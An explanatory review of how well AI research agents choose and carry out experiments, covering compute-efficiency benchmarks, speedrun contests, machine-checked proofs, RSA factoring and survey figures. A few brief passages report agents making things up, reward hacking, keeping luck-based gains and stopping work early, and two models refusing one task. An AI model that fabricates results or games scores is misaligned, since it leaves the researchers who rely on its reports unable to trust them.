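| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
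| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 therefore used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt. The comparison favors the experts in one way, because it sets the models' average attempt against the best human one. It favors the models in another, because these experts could not ask a model for advice, as most AI researchers in 2026 can. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's pay.

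The large differences between models are good evidence that the choice of experiments matters. With the same Coder, Opus 5.5 was about 19 times as efficient as GPT-5. TasteVal never changes the Coder, so it cannot show how much a better one would add.

Separating the two roles does not seem to have hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.84 when it only chose the experiments and 0.80 when it also coded them, although the uncertainty is large enough that there could be a moderate difference. Having it do both jobs cost about half as much.

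### The three-month doubling

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months) after that. Final scores, measured relative to the experts' scores, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

These results can differ because progress within an attempt usually slows down. Suppose an expert works for 40 hours but reaches 95% of their final score after 10. A model that ends at 95% has a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25, while one that ends at 100% has a multiplier of 1. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30, while the relative score rose only from 1.01 to 1.14. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from models reaching the stage where small gains take an expert many hours.

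"Twice the taste" means reaching the same score in half the time on the same processor, not finding ideas that are twice as good. The measure is still valid, since saving processor time is valuable.

More thinking between experiments may also raise efficiency. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep working while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often wrote down predictions and reasons to stop the experiment early. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so there may be no improvement. It also cost 53% more.

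### What the Researchers proposed

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality into four categories: tuned (an existing recipe with adjusted settings), composed (a new combination of known parts), modified (a known part with a changed structure) and invented (at least one new part). It classified none of them as invented, nor any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts.

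The experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The tasks may not need inventions, or 40 hours may be too short for one to be worthwhile. The most efficient models also mostly combined known parts, which fits the earlier finding that language models tend to connect existing work.

Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and often put several training runs into one experiment, which made it harder to drop a bad idea early. But the experts wrote less complete instructions. The monitor rejected 5.6 descriptions per expert attempt and 0.5 per attempt by Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the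 rejected expert descriptions were rejected for missing details that a coder could not safely fill in.

Real research also rarely comes with a reliable score. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation set, so the models had to build their own tests. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had the scores.

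The results also may not extend to the large experiments that leading laboratories run in parallel, because all eight tasks fit on one processor and take little time to score. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task, so their results cover seven. Keeping the tasks secret protects them but also prevents other researchers from checking them. The Coder is a Claude model too, and Claude Researchers may write instructions that suit it. The drop from 84% to 42% when GPT-5 coded Sonnet's ideas is a reason to test this, though a Coder that can fix bugs should depend less on how well the instructions suit it.

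### Where the two studies agree

In both studies, the models of late 2025 were well behind the best people on tasks that people had worked on seriously. Opus 4.5 reached 19.7 minutes on the speedrun, when the human record was 2.1 minutes. On TasteVal, the experts matched the final scores of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with about an eighth of the processor time that either model used.

The mathematics task seems to contradict this, since Sonnet matched the best student there. But a student's assignment is a lower bar than an expert's work, and the search could also make up for poor choices by testing many more ideas. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 proposed about 40 experiments per attempt on TasteVal, compared with 500 ideas in the search. The speedrun search was larger still. If every idea had run for its full 25 minutes on eight processors, it would have used

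*800 × 8 × 25/60 ≈ 2,700 processor hours*,

compared with 40 in a TasteVal attempt.

The studies differ more clearly on how Opus 4.5 compares with GPT-5. Opus did much better in the speedrun search, but the two models had the same multiplier on TasteVal, where GPT-5 had the higher average score. In the search, each model coded its own ideas and GPT-5's code failed more often, so some of Opus's lead there may have come from its coding rather than its ideas. But the TasteVal intervals are too wide to rule out a real difference in ideas.

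### Newer models on the speedrun

Researchers have since run newer models on the speedrun for much longer, but with one agent both choosing ideas and coding them. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reported on two weeks of work by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. In this version of the contest, agents try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible, mainly by changing the optimizer, the rule that updates the model's weights. After about 10,000 runs, Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

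A critic whose posts appear on the website Trendshift argued that nearly all the gains came from human records and proposals the agents had read online, and that none of the agents' new ideas had worked. If so, the result is better evidence of how well the agents develop ideas than of how well they form them, because they were combining and tuning other people's methods.

Prime Intellect then tested 18 models in 153 runs of up to eight days each, with eight processors per run (*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*). Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports how much of the gap between the starting program and the human record each model closed. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7%, Opus 5 53.6%, Opus 4.8 39.4% and GPT-5.5 8.1%. Kimi K3 closed 52.2% in one scaffold and 45.8% in another. The runs also differed in length, from less than a day to more than eight days.

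The starting point matters at least as much. In July, METR (2026) started agents from a speedrun program that people had already improved 77 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs, because the agents had kept changes that scored well by luck. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real but modest improvements. METR estimates, very roughly, that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour, and that agents give better value than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,000, depending on the model.

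In the January search, GPT-5 improved a slow baseline but not a highly optimised program. Opus 4.8 likewise came close to the experts on TasteVal's new tasks but added little where people had already used up the easier ideas. Finding ideas and coding them both get harder at that point, so either could explain the small gain.

### Choosing experiments and questions in other fields

Agents are less impressive when they have to choose a laboratory experiment from incomplete records. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics, with the evidence the laboratory had at the time. The agents had to commit to a next step but not carry it out. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The criteria are based on the laboratory's actual decisions, so an agent could lose points for a different choice that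 would have worked just as well. TasteVal avoids this problem by scoring the results of the experiments.

Choosing the research question, the part of taste that TasteVal leaves out, may be harder still. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A model that designs experiments well may therefore still depend on people to find a problem worth studying.

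## What laboratories report from using research agents

People also chose the problem in most of the large projects that AI companies described in 2026. The accounts differ more on who found the method and who wrote the code. Several of the projects are in mathematics, where generating an idea means finding a route to a proof, and developing it means writing out and checking every step.

| Project | Who set the goal | Who found the method | Who wrote the code or formal proof |
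|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | A researcher at Anthropic | Mathematicians, in the 1990s | Claude agents |
| Factoring a 270-digit number | A researcher at Anthropic | Mathematicians, decades ago | Programmers wrote it and Claude adapted it |
| Disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | OpenAI, which included it in a set of test problems | OpenAI's model | Mathematicians checked the written proof |
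| Proof of the local smoothing conjecture | A mathematician who posed the problem in 1991 | OpenAI's model | OpenAI's model |

### A known proof, rewritten for a computer

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Mathematicians expected the project to take years.

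Claude agents finished first. In September 2026, Anthropic described how its researcher Tianyi Peng set dozens of agents to work on Fermat's Last Theorem. In 11 days, they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 smaller theorems, 29,500 of which are used in the final proof. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof that three other mathematicians had written. Peng's only mathematical input was occasional instructions about priorities, such as asking for one important theorem to be "done soon".

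The project was therefore almost entirely development. Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The agents still had to fill in steps that a proof written for people skips because they seem obvious, since Lean accepts no gaps. They also had to define many concepts that Lean's standard library, Mathlib, did not contain.

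People supplied the organisation as well as the route. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The work succeeded after Peng's team moved it to a platform called Prove2Me, according to DAPLab (2026). Peng built the platform with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, and both Peng and Chen belong to DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University. Prove2Me links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can look up which ones are ready to prove.

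Anthropic later repeated the project without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that one lead agent and 999 helpers shared a database and finished in 28.7 hours. The agents used a third as many output tokens as the original project, and their proof was a seventh as long.

The agents in the second run started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) already proved in the first run. Breaking the theorem into milestones is a large part of planning, and this had been done for them, so the result does not show that the agents could do everything alone. The second run also used a newer model and many more agents, so the comparison cannot show how much of the saving came from any one change. Anthropic's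 *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the model, summarizes the result by saying that it "formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours".

### New hardware for an old method

RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can split a certain large number into its two prime factors. Cryptographers measure progress in factoring with a published list of challenge numbers. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit (270-digit) number from the list, and *RSA-896* gives the two primes (Weis, 2026).

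Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that the work took ten days and about 30 processor-years. If the computation ran for all ten days, it needed on average

*30 × 365 / 10 ≈ 1,100 processors*.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that these were idle machines. The method was the general number field sieve, which mathematicians developed decades ago, so *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such records, calls the year's factoring results "faster engineering, not a math break".

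Agents at Google DeepMind contributed more to the method. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Because people and agents worked together, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the idea.

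### When the model finds the method

A wave can focus into a very sharp peak. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that it can do so only briefly, so its average over a stretch of time is much less extreme. Mathematicians had proved this claim, called the local smoothing conjecture, in two dimensions by 2019.

On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model proved it in every dimension. The key step was a new auxiliary differential equation, which is not part of the original problem but helps to solve it. Yang Liang (2026) describes this step and the earlier results in a Chinese report on OpenAI's announcement for the news site DoNews. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the smallest sets that contain a line segment in every direction. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

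This is strong evidence that a model can form a decisive idea. The problem was 35 years old, and specialists who knew the earlier methods had not got beyond two dimensions, so there was no known plan for the model to fill in.

Another example is OpenAI's disproof, in May 2026, of the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős and had not singled out this one. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

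In other cases, people dispute where the idea came from. In September, OpenAI spent millions of dollars running roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been doing closely related research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster asked publicly whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work. If it had, people supplied part of the idea, even if the agents wrote the whole proof.

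A model can also take a method from its training data without crediting anyone. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* identifies a passage in an OpenAI manuscript that closely resembles part of a ten-year-old paper the manuscript does not cite. As with the AI proposals that Gupta and Pruthi examined, the resemblance does not prove copying, but it makes the model's contribution harder to judge.

### Why testing is cheap in mathematics

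OpenAI's model finished a Lean version of the local smoothing proof one day after the original. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. When a step fails, Lean shows where, and the model can try again without a laboratory, a training run or an expert's opinion. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that one cycle of machine-learning research includes 12 hours of experiments.

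Lean also mostly solves the problem of unfaithful code, because a proof that passes Lean's checker proves the statement it was written for. Factoring has the same advantage, since anyone can multiply Weis's two primes and compare the product with the original number.

Tests that are easy to run can also help a model form ideas. Anthropic reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to check its hypotheses while working on new results. This can expose a wrong idea before the agent has built much on it.

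Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If someone translates a theorem about prime numbers and accidentally assumes a number that is both even and odd, any conclusion follows, because no such number exists. Lean will then accept a correct proof of a worthless statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib.

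A Lean proof may also cover only part of a paper. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many.

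Even a complete formal proof can leave mathematicians without an explanation. Henry Yuen, who helped build Prove2Me, read an OpenAI paper on quantum information and found its key step deep in the text, not marked as important. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". OpenAI similarly calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the local smoothing proof. The company asked outside experts to organise groups to study the results.

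A theorem also does not always lead directly to useful software. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that the model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow certain computations must be, with a proof checked in Lean. Yang Liang notes that researchers still have to find algorithms that achieve the possible speed-ups and put them to use. Much of that development work has yet to begin.

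### What the usage figures measure

OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a November 2026 survey of more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, reports that 68% had used it to develop research ideas and 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The 68% figure counts scientists who used ChatGPT this way, whether it supplied a project's central idea or only suggested improvements to one. It is probably higher than it would be among all scientists, because the sample leaves out those who don't use ChatGPT. The 98% figure measures expectations, so it doesn't show whether AI has sped up discovery.

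Shares of code need similar care. Claude agents wrote all the new Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, so their share was 100%, although mathematicians had supplied the entire route. Counting lines is also a poor way to measure work. The second version proved the same theorem with about

*13 million / 7 ≈ 1.9 million lines*,

and nobody would conclude that its agents had done a seventh of the research. A share of research would be harder still to define, because choosing a good problem may take one sentence and testing it may take thousands of runs.

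### What agents still do badly

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer. They do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Anthropic also reports that individual agents still make things up and engage in reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the intended task.

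The Fermat projects fit this description, because the first agents needed Prove2Me to coordinate and the second team had a lead agent that assigned tasks to the rest.

Agents are also known to stop too early. Anthropic's user guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, includes advice for when the model ends its turn before the work is done, and for when coding agents repeat existing code instead of merging it. During the second Fermat run, the harness sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left, about one every hour and a half, each encouraging it to continue. Jiang and colleagues found that most of their agents stopped well before time ran out.

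These faults mostly concern carrying out work rather than choosing it, partly because a user guide assumes that the user already has a task.

### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Companies choose which of these projects to publish, and publishing successes is better for business. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, calls its ten results "a selection".

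OpenAI's larger release on 6 October gives a better idea of the success rate. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents it as a broad range of new results from an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted results on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the model had tried. OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved, which is about 234 problems, so the model fully solved

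*234 / 4,000 ≈ 6%*

of the problems it attempted. This is a remarkable rate for open research problems, but it is also very different from the impression that a list of successes gives. An earlier OpenAI announcement had mentioned a rate of 45%.

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Including failed attempts, and assuming they cost as much as the successful ones, each fully solved problem cost between $1,700 and $17,000.

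OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results in the same release, so readers cannot tell how much guidance the model received on the others. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, nevertheless credits the papers with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians have yet to understand. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by searching through many candidates.

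None of these projects had a comparison group. Anthropic's claim that Claude helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible" software migrations depends on what the engineers could have done without Claude, and no second team attempted the migrations without it. Buzzard's project is the closest comparison for the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, but its members did not have the agents' computing budget. TasteVal compares models with people on the same tasks, but those tasks are much smaller than these projects.
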